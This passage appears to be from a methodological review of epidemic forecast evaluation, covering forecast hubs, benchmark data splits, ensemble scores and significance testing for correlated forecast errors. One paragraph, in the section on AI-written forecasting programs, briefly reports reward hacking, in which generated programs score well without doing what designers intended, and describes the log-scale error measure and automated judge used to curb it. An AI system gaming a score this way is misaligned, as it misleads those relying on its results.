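A hub sets a schedule for submitting forecasts but, unlike a rolling test in a research paper, does not set one for refitting models. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the US hub put no restrictions on the information or code behind a forecast. A team could refit from scratch every week, leave its model unchanged all year, switch methods partway through or adjust the output by hand. The 2013–14 contest also let teams change their method midway, provided they described the change. In 2017–18, the top entry in CDC's challenge was an ensemble of human judgements.

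A hub's score measures a whole forecasting process, including the model, the refits, the data cleaning and the people who notice when a forecast looks absurd. This is what a health agency needs to know about, because it will receive the forecasts that process produces. But the score is nearly useless for finding out whether refitting helps, because a team that refits weekly will almost certainly differ in many other ways from one that refits yearly.

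Cramer and colleagues make the same point about model features in general. Their hub did not collect experiments in which a team added or removed one feature, and they warn that other differences between models would confound any comparison drawn from the archive. A team could run such an experiment by submitting the same model twice each week, once frozen and once refitted. This need not distort the official forecast, because FluSight has let teams mark extra models to be left out of the ensemble.

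The forecasting process can also change completely while the model keeps its name. Influpaint is a diffusion model, a neural network that generates plausible epidemic curves from random noise. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that its first version, entered in 2022–23, produced curves that did not join up properly with the observed weeks. In 2023–24, it ranked 20th of 27 models, with a relative WIS of 1.10. Its developers kept refining the training data and the algorithm, and in 2024–25 it was among the top models. Its average score over the three seasons would therefore not describe the performance of any version that anyone can run now.

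### Live results from COVID-19 and influenza

Three large evaluations cover the early seasons of the current format. The table gives each hub ensemble's WIS relative to a persistence baseline.

| Hub and period | Outcome | Models scored | Relative WIS of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 hub, April 2020 to October 2021 | Deaths | 28 | 0.61 |
| European COVID-19 hub, March 2021 to March 2022 | Cases and deaths | 29 | 0.71 |
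| FluSight, 2021–22 | Influenza admissions | 23 | 0.82 |
| FluSight, 2022–23 | Influenza admissions | 18 | 0.77 |

The European figure is the median over many separate scores, and the US counts include the ensemble and the baseline. The rows are hard to compare because persistence is harder to beat for some outcomes and periods than for others. But the ensemble did well in each row. It ranked first in the US COVID-19 evaluation, and second and then fifth in FluSight. In Europe, it beat 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths.

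Cramer and colleagues scored 79 weeks of forecasts for the US and its states and territories. Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline. The best individual model, UMass-MechBayes, had a relative WIS of 0.63, close to the ensemble's, and the worst model had 3.17. The ensemble produced the best forecast for a given place and week less often than any other model, but it was the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, while three models' intervals contained it less than 35% of the time.

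The European ensemble's lead shrank more at longer horizons for cases than for deaths. Its median relative WIS worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead for cases, but only from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths. Sherratt and colleagues suggest that deaths are easier to predict because they follow infections after a long and variable delay, which smooths the series, and because authorities revise death counts less.

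In FluSight, individual models' performance varied much more between seasons than the ensemble's. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, which simulates how the disease spreads, went from slightly worse than persistence in the first season (relative WIS 1.02) to the best model in the hub in the second (0.61). CMU-TimeSeries, a statistical model, was the only model to beat the ensemble in both seasons.

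The figures for states and territories in CDC's newer analysis imply that the FluSight ensemble's WIS was 0.73 times the baseline's in 2022–23, 0.74 in 2023–24 and 0.60 in 2024–25. The 2022–23 ratio differs from the 0.77 in the table because the newer analysis leaves out the first weeks of the season and everything after February.

### An ensemble tested on past seasons and then live

*Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the few cases in which forecasters published results from old seasons, fixed their method and then entered it in a hub. Four teams supplied forecasts from 21 models for seven seasons, 2010–11 to 2016–17. Before looking at how well the models had done, the group wrote down five ways of combining them, from equal weights to separate weights for every target and region.

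They compared the five by leaving out one season at a time, estimating the weights on the other six and scoring the season left out. CDC's score at the time was the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to values close to the outcome,

$$S=\exp\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right),$$

so higher was better. For weekly influenza-like illness, "close" meant within half a percentage point. The best of the five used one set of weights for weekly targets and another for seasonal ones, such as the peak week. It scored 0.406, barely ahead of two alternatives at 0.404 and 0.400. The group committed to it before the 2017–18 season.

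In live use in 2017–18, the ensemble's score fell to 0.337, 17% lower than in the earlier test. One live season can't show how much of the drop came from the earlier test overstating the ensemble's performance and how much came from the severity of the season. The earlier test was not a rolling-origin test, since the weights for 2010–11 came entirely from later seasons, and some of the older data were available only in revised form. But 2017–18 was also one of the most severe seasons on record, and in some regions the peak was more than 20% above any seen before.

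The chosen ensemble's ranking held up better in the live season than its score did. It beat all 21 of its component models, as it had in the earlier test, and came second of 29 entries in CDC's challenge. It also beat the plain average of the models CDC had received, which scored 0.321. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because more than two thirds of the models in CDC's average were not in the group's ensemble. The results still convinced CDC to use the weighted ensemble as its main forecast in 2018–19, although FluSight has since returned to an unweighted one.

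### AI-written models in the 2025–26 season

ERA, an AI system that writes forecasting programs, beat the CDC ensemble by 11% for 2024–25, but that gain came at least largely from revised data. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tested ERA's successor live by submitting its forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV to the hubs during the season.

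An ensemble of the machine-written models consistently matched or beat the hubs' own ensembles. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier study, report that this ensemble topped the leader board for all three diseases and call its real-time performance convincing. Revised data can't explain this result, because they weren't available when the forecasts were made. The RSV forecasts are especially impressive, since the system had little past data to develop its programs on.

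The live test covered only one winter, and the three diseases were not independent trials because they shared that season and much of the same reporting system. Bracher and Funk point out that relative performance can vary markedly over time. They also note that the method had changed from selecting one program to combining several, so the live success does not support the earlier 11% figure.

To find out why the system worked, Martinson and colleagues had to rerun it on past data with parts changed, because a live season happens only once and every variant would need its own entry. They found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program scores well without doing what its designers wanted. An automated judge also helped keep the programs faithful to the scientific theories they were meant to implement.

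### Missing forecasts, short records and late entries

Teams join late, skip holidays and leave out difficult states. Influpaint submitted 76% of the possible forecasts in 2022–23, and its mean WIS was 61.1, apparently better than the baseline's 67.7. When the hub adjusted for which forecasts each model had made, using pairwise comparisons, Influpaint's relative WIS was 1.05, slightly worse than the baseline. The forecasts Influpaint missed must have been harder than average.

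The adjustment works poorly for models that submit very few forecasts, so evaluators also require a minimum share. Cramer and colleagues required forecasts in at least 60% of the weeks, and found that varying this threshold barely changed the rankings. FluSight's evaluation required forecasts for at least 75% of the targets. However, a threshold can exclude useful forecasts. During the steep rise and peak of influenza from October 2022 to January 2023, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes. That model, which was based on human judgement, submitted too few forecasts over the season to enter the main comparison.

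Changes of method would be easier to handle if hubs recorded them. The European hub asked teams for a short description when they joined but did not track later changes, so readers can't tell from its archive whether a model improved because its developers rewrote it. Requiring a new description with every change, as the 2013–14 rule did, would largely fix this. Version numbers and the date of the last refit would be even more useful, and recording them would take teams very little effort.

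A short forecasting record is harder to fix. FluSight has collected forecasts of hospital admissions only since 2021–22, and its set of models changes every year, so CDC's analysts could not use one season's scores to weight models in the next. Backtests on vintage data can add older seasons where those data exist, but they bring back the problem of choosing a method with hindsight.

Live forecasts can also affect what they predict. If people stay at home because of an alarming forecast, admissions may fall and the forecast will score badly even though it was reasonable when issued. Cramer and colleagues mention this feedback as a general difficulty in epidemic forecasting. A backtest of a new model avoids it, since nobody at the time saw that model's forecasts.

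Researchers with a new model most commonly face the problem that past seasons are closed to new submissions. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) presents a network that incorporates the equations of a standard epidemic model. Its developers simulated four-week forecasts for Italy's 2023–24 season under the rules of Influcast, the Italian hub, and added their scores as the last row of the hub's table. The other teams in the table made their forecasts without knowing how the season would end, so the comparison can suggest that the new model is competitive but can't establish where it would have ranked.

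Bracher and Funk recommend testing new models prospectively in hubs, and carefully rebuilding the real-time data whenever a test has to be retrospective. Software for rebuilding these data is starting to appear, including EpiBenchmark, which fetches old data vintages and freezes them so that others can repeat the scoring. It makes sense to run a vintage backtest first, label it as one, and then enter the hub. A team that finishes a new influenza model in June has to wait until about November to submit its first forecast, and until the following May or June for a full season of scores.

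## How do research benchmarks divide their data, and why do many papers still use one split?

Researchers usually introduce a new forecasting method in a paper that tests it on past data, rather than in a hub, and they decide for themselves where training ends and testing begins. Papers on neural networks for regional epidemics often use a single split.

### Cola-GNN, EpiGNN and EARTH

Many of these networks are graph neural networks, which treat each region as a node and learn how much weight to give data from other regions. Cola-GNN was one of the first for influenza. In *Graph Message Passing with Cross-location Attentions for Long-term ILI Prediction* (2019), Deng, Wang and colleagues trained it on the first 50% of each series, used the next 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the last 30%. The model used 20 weeks of data to forecast 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 15 weeks ahead.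 They left out one-week forecasts because surveillance data usually arrive at least a week late.

*EpiGNN* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reused the same three influenza datasets and 50/20/30 split to test a new graph network. It forecast influenza 3, 5, 10 and 15 weeks ahead, and added two COVID-19 datasets, forecasting 3, 7 and 14 days ahead. The length and dates of each series show roughly what its test period contained.

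| Dataset | Whole series | Test period | Waves in the test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 47 Japanese prefectures | 348 weeks, 2012–2019 | 104 weeks | Two seasons |
| Influenza, 49 US states | 360 weeks, 2010–2017 | 108 weeks | Two seasons |
| Influenza, 10 US regions | 785 weeks, 2002–2017 | 236 weeks | Four or five seasons |
| COVID-19, 35 Spanish areas | 122 days, February to June 2020 | 37 days from mid-May | The end of the first wave |
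| COVID-19, 8 Australian states and territories | 556 days, January 2020 to August 2021 | 167 days from mid-February 2021 | The start of the Delta wave |

(Deng and colleagues give 4.5 test seasons for the US states and 2.1 for the US regions, but the lengths of the series imply the reverse.)

The Spanish test is the weakest of the five. The network trained on the rise and peak of the first wave, and its test began when that wave had largely passed, so a good score can't show whether the network would have predicted a rise.

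Training on the US regional data stops after 392 weeks, in about 2010, so the newest training data are three years old when the test period begins and seven and a half years old when it ends. The series counts patients rather than their share of all visits, so it also rises when more clinics join the surveillance network. A model fitted to data up to 2010 can't learn from later growth in reporting.

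Neither the Cola-GNN paper nor the EpiGNN paper includes a persistence baseline, which uses the last observed value as the forecast. Deng and colleagues compared Cola-GNN with four linear models and four neural networks. The simplest method in the EpiGNN paper forecasts the average of the 20 observations in the lookback window, so it lags behind every rise and fall. For forecasts three weeks ahead in the US regions, its RMSE was 2,552, compared with 757 for a linear autoregression. Beating this average therefore doesn't show that a network would beat persistence.

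A persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, would have been especially informative for the Australian data. Xie and colleagues describe the data as daily new cases, with a mean of 539 per state or territory. Over 8 areas and 556 days, that comes to about 2.4 million cases, but Australia had recorded only about 35,000 by August 2021. The series may instead be a total that changes slowly, such as the number of people currently infected. The scores fit this explanation, since at three days the linear autoregression had an RMSE of 85, while the six neural networks other than EpiGNN ranged from 128 to 254. EpiGNN, which includes its own linear autoregression for COVID-19, scored 71, and persistence might also have done well.

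*Epidemiology-Aware Neural ODE with Continuous Disease Transmission Graph* (2024) introduces EARTH, which combines a neural network with the equations of a standard epidemic model so that one region's influence on another can change continuously. The paper tests EARTH on three epidemic datasets. Lyu and colleagues list this evaluation, along with those of Cola-GNN and EpiGNN, among those without a rolling test. By the definitions used here, Cola-GNN and EpiGNN were frozen models tested from many origins.

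### Arguments for a single split

Fitting a model once saves computing time compared with refitting it repeatedly, although the saving is modest for small networks. Deng and colleagues report that Cola-GNN took 0.21 seconds for each pass through the training data for the US states, with at most 1,500 passes, so each fit took about five minutes at most. With six horizons and ten repetitions, the whole experiment on that dataset needed up to about five hours on one graphics card. Refitting every eight weeks through the 108-week test period, on training windows of the same length, would have raised this to about three days, which is inconvenient but feasible. Computing time is a better reason to fit only once for much larger networks, or for daily series that cover several years.

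A single split is also easy to describe and repeat. Two dates define it, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a refit interval, a window length or a rule for retuning. But percentages alone describe the split poorly, because the boundaries move whenever somebody adds a year of data. A rolling test needs a longer description, which its designers can supply as code and a list of origins.

Many authors value a shared split because it lets them compare a new model with published scores. Xie and colleagues copied Cola-GNN's scores from the earlier work and marked them as copied. Their RMSEs for the linear autoregression and for CNNRNN-Res, an older neural network, exactly match those of Deng and colleagues in all 24 cases that both papers cover. Reusing published scores saves work and prevents authors from weakening a competing model by training it badly.

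Published scores for the same model can differ between papers. For five-week-ahead forecasts in Japan, Cola-GNN's RMSE is 1,156 in the 2019 version of its paper and 1,117 in Xie and colleagues' table. That 3.4% difference is more than half the 5.6% average advantage that Xie and colleagues report for EpiGNN over the best competitor on influenza. When many groups reuse the same two test seasons, some of the models reported as best will have come first by luck.

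A shared design can also keep a poor choice in use for years. Jafari and colleagues describe this happening with a benchmark that TimesNet, a general forecasting network, made popular. It uses one national series of influenza-like illness, with an input of 36 weeks and horizons of 24, 36, 48 and 60 weeks. The PatchTST, iTransformer and Time-LLM papers then adopted the same design, although health agencies want forecasts up to about four weeks ahead. Even with a shared design, different papers reported conflicting scores for the same models. The paper on Time-LLM, which adapts a language model to forecasting, reports clear gains over PatchTST on this benchmark. When Jafari and colleagues tested both at one to four weeks on regional data, PatchTST did better, with an average squared error of 0.439 compared with 0.724 for Time-LLM.

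The best argument for a single split is that some models will be frozen in use. If a hospital buys forecasting software whose parameters never change, refitting the model during the test would not measure how that software will perform. The model's age during the test should still match its age in use. Developers would normally train on all the data available before release, so the three-year gap in the US regional test would not normally occur in practice. A single fit also shows only how a model released on one date performed. To see whether the result depends on the year of release, a developer could run a rolling test with yearly refits, fitting a model each summer, freezing it for the following season and comparing the seasons.

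Jafari and colleagues provide some evidence on how much accuracy a model loses when it is fitted only once. They refitted PatchTST from scratch on all the data to date every 200, 100, 50 or 10 weeks. The average squared error fell from 0.439 with the longest interval to 0.422 with the shortest, or about 4% (2% in RMSE). The same model fitted once also scored 0.439, so the longest interval probably meant no refit during the test. For this model and this long-established series, a single split gave nearly the same accuracy as frequent refitting. The result is weak evidence about a new disease, for which a few more months of data could double the training set.

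### Placing the split by epidemic phase

A fixed percentage can place the boundary at any phase of an epidemic, which is why the Spanish test missed the rise. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue for choosing the boundary by phase instead. For an epidemic with one wave, they train on a small early part, such as the first 10% of a simulated outbreak, so that the model has to forecast through the peak and beyond. For an epidemic with repeated waves, they place the boundary after at least one full cycle, near the start of the next wave.

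A split that puts the hardest part of an epidemic to predict in the test set is better than one made at an arbitrary percentage. For influenza-like illness, Su and colleagues used data from the summer of 2022 to the summer of 2025 and trained on the first 70%. The training data ended around the beginning of September 2024, so the model was trained on two seasons and tested on a third.

But the result depends on one origin, from which Su and colleagues' model, EpiNode, forecast the whole remaining period of about 47 weeks without receiving new data. In the region they highlight, its RMSE was 0.0093, compared with 0.0209 for the next best method. They report the variation between runs with different random seeds, which shows how much training varies but not how the method would do in another season. Five of the ten competing methods put the peak 28 weeks late, probably because their forecasts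 were highest at the end of the test period. Such errors matter a great deal for a seasonal outlook but much less for a hub forecast, which is made again every week.

The comparison also leaves out the most obvious simple forecast, repeating last year's season. EpiNode itself repeats the latest cycle to extend the seasonal part of the series, so this step alone may account for some of its advantage.

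Choosing the boundary by phase also requires hindsight when the epidemic is new, because nobody knows during an outbreak that 10% of it has passed. A rolling test includes the early phase without anyone having to identify it first, and the researcher can still report errors before and after the peak separately.

### IDOBE divides outbreaks instead of time

A neural network can't learn much from the first weeks of a single outbreak. Adiga and colleagues designed IDOBE for forecasters that have little history for the current outbreak but can learn from earlier ones. It contains 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases from 248 locations, with records going back to smallpox in 1910. They cut long surveillance series into single waves at the low points between peaks, kept waves of 8 to 52 weeks, and then added four weeks of data at each end.

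They tested two groups of methods in different ways:

- For ARIMA and exponential smoothing, they fitted a new model at every origin, on an expanding window that began with the first eight weeks of the outbreak. Each fit used only that outbreak.
- For nine neural networks, they shuffled the outbreaks and put 60% in training, 20% in validation and 20% in testing. They trained each network once. During the test, the network received more of each new outbreak as it developed, but its parameters stayed fixed.

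Both groups forecast one to four weeks ahead, so the forecast origin moves in both. Lyu and colleagues therefore list IDOBE as having rolling evaluation, even though most of its models are never refitted. They give the same label to a 2024 benchmark by Dey and colleagues, which covers single-series forecasts on 15 epidemic datasets.

The random division tests transfer, meaning whether patterns learned from some outbreaks help to forecast others. This is a sensible test for an agency that wants a trained model ready before the next outbreak. However, it does not test whether a model fitted to the past keeps working later, because the division ignores dates, so a network can train on an outbreak from 2024 and be tested on one from 2021.

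The results can't show whether refitting is better than training once, because the refitted models and the networks also learn from very different amounts of data. ARIMA has only eight observations at its first origin, while the networks have trained on about 6,500 outbreaks. Over all four horizons, WIS divided by the observed value was 3.3 for the best networks, 5.7 for exponential smoothing and 6.4 for ARIMA. Exponential smoothing had the lowest normalised squared error. It also did best before the peak, while a transformer network did best after it, so the top-ranked model depends on which phase is tested.

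Adiga and colleagues describe the test outbreaks as completely unseen. The test records are separate entries, but they probably share a lot of information with the training records. Suppose one winter's influenza wave produces an outbreak in each of the 50 states. A random division puts about 30 of them in training and 10 in testing. If a test state has four neighbours, the chance that at least one is in the training set is $1-0.4^4$, or about 97%. The network can then learn how steeply that winter's wave rose in a neighbouring state, including in weeks after the test forecast is made.

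Two features of IDOBE further increase the overlap between training and test data. It includes both cases and hospital admissions for COVID-19, so the same wave in the same state can appear in training as cases and in testing as admissions, or the reverse. Successive waves also overlap because each includes four extra weeks at each end. If one wave ends where the next begins, the two share about eight weeks of observations, and the random division can put one wave in training and the other in testing.

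How much this helps the networks is unknown. They receive no place names or dates, so they can't match an outbreak to the one in a neighbouring state, but they can learn growth rates and wave shapes that were typical of that winter. The stock-index experiment by Meyer and colleagues showed that a shared shock can lower errors indirectly like this. Keeping all outbreaks of one disease in one season on the same side of the split would remove most of the overlap. To simulate a new pathogen, a researcher would have to leave a whole disease out of the training data. In the present split, a network tested on a measles outbreak has already trained on about 900 other measles outbreaks.

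### EpiCastBench tests many datasets from few dates

*EpiCastBench* contains 40 datasets on eight diseases, including 21 on COVID-19 and nine on dengue. Each dataset covers several regions and has between 60 and 2,088 observations. The benchmark compares 15 models at three horizons: 7, 14 and 30 days for daily data; 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data; and 6, 12 and 24 months for monthly data.

The paper calls its protocol "fixed-origin" in one place and a "rolling-window evaluation scheme" in another. Its error formulas settle the question. If the training period has $N$ observations and the horizon is $h$, the mean absolute error is

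$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac1h\sum_{t=N+1}^{N+h}|Y_t-\hat Y_t|.$$

The sum covers one block of values immediately after the training data. Each dataset therefore provides one forecast origin for each horizon, and the 7-day score averages the errors at one to seven days ahead.

With only one test block, the end date of a series determines which period is tested. Both US influenza datasets end on 20 September 2020, so the four-week test falls in late August and September, and the 12-week test starts no earlier than late June. Neither test includes an influenza season, so a model can score well by predicting that influenza activity will stay low. Using forecast origins in earlier winters would have made a much more useful test from the same data.

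*EpiCastBench* includes a baseline called Naive, which it describes as relying on the last observation. Naive had the highest median error at every horizon, and the paper takes this as evidence that the task is hard and the advanced models are effective. The individual scores make this doubtful. For COVID-19 in Belgium over seven days, Naive had an RMSE of 291, while the best model had 4.4 and most of the others were below 15. A true last-value forecast could be that far off only if cases had dropped sharply overnight, and then the other models should have had large errors too. An error of this size would be more typical of a forecast that repeats the average of the whole pandemic. Until someone checks the code, these results can't be used to judge how a last-value forecast compares with the other models.

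### The protocols compared

The main test by Jafari and colleagues, from June 2026, is closer to what an agency does. They used about 20 years of weekly influenza-like illness data for ten US regions, divided each series by date and forecast one to four weeks ahead. They fitted each model once, except in the refitting experiment with PatchTST. Their simplest competitor was ARIMA, and they again included no persistence baseline. At four weeks, ARIMA scored only 0.546 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than predicting the average of the observed values.

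A second test held out entire regions instead of later dates, and PatchTST's squared error at one week rose from 0.127 to 0.166. If the training and test regions cover the same weeks, this design has the same weakness as IDOBE's random division.

The table sets these tests beside SpatialEpiBench, the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues.

| Test | Refitting during the test | Data version | Origins | Simplest baseline |
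|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (Cola-GNN) | None | Finalised | Weekly, about 100 to 235 | Linear autoregression |
| Xie and colleagues (EpiGNN) | None | Finalised | Weekly or daily, about 35 to 235 | Average of the lookback window |
| Su and colleagues (EpiNode) | None | Finalised | One for each series | ARIMA |
| Adiga and colleagues (IDOBE), statistical models | At every origin | Finalised | Weekly within each outbreak | Exponential smoothing |
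| Adiga and colleagues (IDOBE), neural networks | None | Finalised | Weekly within each outbreak | Exponential smoothing |
| *EpiCastBench* | None | Finalised | One for each dataset and horizon | Naive, with doubtful scores |
| Jafari and colleagues | None, except in one experiment | Version available at the forecast date | Weekly in the test period | ARIMA |
| Lyu and colleagues (SpatialEpiBench) | Every 8 observations | Finalised | Every observation after the first 100 | Persistence |

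None of these tests combines regular refitting, data vintages and a persistence baseline. McDonald and colleagues had combined all three in their 2021 study of COVID-19 cases, using simple regressions that they could refit every day. Vintages are probably the hardest of the three to add, because few of the older series in these benchmarks have archived past versions. A persistence baseline needs only the last observed value, so leaving it out is much harder to justify.

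## How much independent evidence do many forecast dates provide?

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored about 9.7 million forecasts submitted to the US COVID-19 hub. About 97% were for individual counties, and all the forecasts came from 73 weekly origins between July 2020 and December 2021. That period contained a late-summer rise in some states, one winter wave, the Delta wave and the start of the Omicron wave. How sure anyone can be that the best model would also be best in the next wave depends on the number of independent errors, which is far smaller than the number of forecasts.

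### Forecasts that overlap

Suppose a researcher makes a four-week-ahead forecast every week. Surprises in weeks 101 to 104 can cause errors in the forecast made in week 100, and surprises in weeks 102 to 105 can cause errors in the one made in week 101, so the two forecasts share three of their four weeks. If every week adds an independent surprise of the same typical size, the errors of forecasts made one week apart have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.5 for forecasts made two weeks apart, 0.25 for three weeks and zero for four or more.

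For $n$ errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho_k$ between origins $k$ steps apart, the variance of the average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

When $n$ is much larger than the horizon, the bracket is close to $1+2(0.75+0.5+0.25)=4$. The variance of the average error is then about four times what it would be if the errors were independent, so 100 origins have an effective sample size of about 25, meaning that about 25 independent errors would give the same precision. Forecasting only every fourth week would have estimated the average error just as precisely.

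With this pattern of overlap, the bracketed term roughly equals the horizon divided by the spacing between origins. At a horizon of 28 days, 100 daily origins therefore provide about as much evidence as 4 independent ones.

The effective sample size also depends on what the researcher averages. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlations between their squares are 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06, and the bracketed term is 2.75. A mean squared error from 100 weekly origins then has an effective sample size of about 36 instead of 25.

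### Errors that persist, and regions that share a wave

One-week-ahead errors on weekly data can be correlated even though the forecast periods don't overlap. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023) found this in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, using 40 weeks of forecasts of cumulative US deaths. For UMass-MechBayes, the best individual model in the US hub's evaluation of death forecasts, the correlation was 0.83 between successive one-week-ahead errors and 0.52 between errors four weeks apart. Putting its correlations at lags of one to four weeks into the formula reduces the 40 forecasts to the equivalent of fewer than 7 independent ones.

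Part of that correlation comes from a jump in the average error between the two halves of the record. The model's forecasts were too low by an average of about 1,060 deaths in the first 20 weeks and about 5,670 in the last 20. The correlation between successive errors was 0.33 within the first half and 0.71 within the second. A model that underestimates a wave tends to keep doing so until the wave turns or somebody changes the model.

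Adding regions helps less than adding independent outbreaks, because a new variant or a cold winter affects many regions at once. If the errors of $m$ regions in the same week all have a correlation of $r$ with one another, the regions count as

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With $r=0.3$, 50 states count as about 3 independent states, and no number of states can count as more than $1/r$, or 3.3. If each of the 50 states has 100 weekly forecasts with the overlap described above, and the two kinds of correlation multiply, the 5,000 forecasts count as about 80 independent forecasts. The true value of $r$ will differ between diseases and models. Lopez and colleagues found that the hub ensemble's relative scores were similar in neighbouring states, with a spatial correlation (Moran's I) of 0.36, but this describes scores averaged over the whole period, so it can't be used as $r$.

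The same problem is more severe in studies that summarise whole windows of time. In *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, Velichko and Mahmoud (2026) moved a 400-day window forward one day at a time, so adjacent windows shared 399 days. They sensibly treat the share of windows with a positive result as a measure of how long an effect lasted, not as a count of successful replications.

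### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual way to ask whether one model's lead could be luck is the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995. It uses the difference in loss on each target, $d_t=L_{1t}-L_{2t}$, where the loss can be a squared error, an absolute error or a WIS. Both models face the same weeks, so taking differences removes much of the variation between easy and hard ones. For $n$ forecasts at horizon $h$, the statistic is

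$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{\hat\omega},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the estimated covariance between differences $j$ origins apart. The sum stops at $h-1$ because overlapping horizons cause no correlation beyond that.

In short records the test finds differences too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore proposed shrinking the statistic,

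$$\mathrm{DM}^*=\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}\;\mathrm{DM},$$

and comparing it with a $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. At horizon 4, the correction multiplies the statistic by 0.96 if there are 100 forecasts and by 0.78 if there are 16.

Suppose one model's WIS is lower by 2 on average over 100 weekly origins, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. Ignoring the correlation between differences gives a standard error of 1 and a statistic of 2.0, which is just significant at the 5% level. If the correlations are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three weeks, the standard error is 2 and the corrected statistic is 0.96. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much by chance.

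Even with the correction, the estimated variance can be negative in short records when the horizon is above 1, and the statistic then cannot be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated 10,000 comparisons of equally accurate forecasts for each of several record lengths. The table gives their results for horizon 4, with errors correlated almost exactly as in the example above. They tested at the 10% level, so a sound test should report a difference in 10% of runs. The last column uses a variant from Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*.

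| Forecasts | Negative variance estimates | False positives if a negative estimate counts as a difference | False positives if it counts as no difference | False positives with the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.2% | 32.1% | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 20.7% | 16.0% | 10.1% |
| 32 | 0.4% | 13.9% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 9.8% |

The variant uses a variance estimate that can't be negative, and it requires stronger evidence. With 20 forecasts, it uses a $t$ distribution with 4 degrees of freedom instead of 19, which raises the 5% threshold from 2.09 to 2.78.

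A test that rarely gives false positives can still miss real differences. In the same setting with 64 forecasts, when one model had twice the mean squared error of the other, the variant detected the difference in only 35% of runs, after adjustment for false positives. But the simulated models made independent errors. Real models tend to miss the same turning points, which should make a difference between them easier to detect.

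The Diebold–Mariano test also assumes that the loss differences behave the same way throughout the record. Coroneo and colleagues saw the errors become much more variable from November 2020, so they tested each half of their 40 weeks separately. Their benchmark was a quadratic curve fitted to the latest five weeks. The hub's ensemble forecasts three and four weeks ahead beat the curve significantly in the first half. They were still more accurate in the second half, but not significantly. No team's one-week-ahead forecasts beat the curve in either half.

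### Resampling blocks of weeks

A block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without a formula for the variance:

1. Calculate the loss difference for every origin, averaged over regions.
2. Divide the series into blocks of consecutive origins.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original.
4. Calculate the mean difference in the new series.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the means as an interval.

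Averaging over regions before resampling keeps each week's regions together, so the resampled series preserve the waves that regions share. Resampling each region separately would treat the regions as independent and make the interval too narrow.

Longer blocks preserve more of the correlation between errors, because resampling loses correlations across block edges, but they leave fewer blocks to resample. In the example with correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the variance should be 4 times that of independent errors. Blocks of 2 weeks give a factor of only 1.75, blocks of 8 weeks about 3.4 and blocks of 16 weeks about 3.7. But 100 weeks contain only six full blocks of 16 weeks, too few for a reliable interval. Coroneo and colleagues, who had 20 weeks in each half, used blocks averaging about 2 weeks as a check on their main test.

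If a model's errors persist through an entire wave, each block should contain a whole wave. A record with three waves then allows only 10 different combinations, and in one out of nine resamples all three blocks are the same wave. No resample can include a wave unlike those three, such as one caused by a much faster-spreading variant. The Diebold–Mariano test fails here too, because its variance estimate covers only a few weeks of correlation and treats later weeks of the same wave as independent evidence.

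If each wave counts as one observation, a few waves provide little evidence about which model is better. When two models are equally good, there is a 25% chance that one of them will win all three waves. The chance that one model wins every wave falls below 5% only when there are at least six. With two or three waves, reporting each wave's result is more honest than attaching a p-value to their average.

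### What a significance test compares when models are refitted

A rolling test with retraining produces errors from many different fits, so it is not obvious what a significant result would be about. An older theory, from the economist Kenneth West (1996), compares two models at the parameter values they would reach with unlimited data. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead test the forecasts that a forecaster would have made from estimated parameters. Their 2003 working paper of the same title calls what is tested the "forecasting method", which includes the model, the way of estimating it and the choice of training window.

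The choice of test can change which model ranks higher. A large model may describe the epidemic correctly and still forecast badly, because 100 weeks of data are too few to estimate its parameters well. The older test would tend to favour the large model, while the test of Giacomini and White can favour a small, wrong model that is easier to estimate. An agency choosing a forecast for next week needs the result of the Giacomini and White test. Because that test counts estimation error, it can also compare the same model fitted with a 50-week window and with a 100-week window, treating them as two methods.

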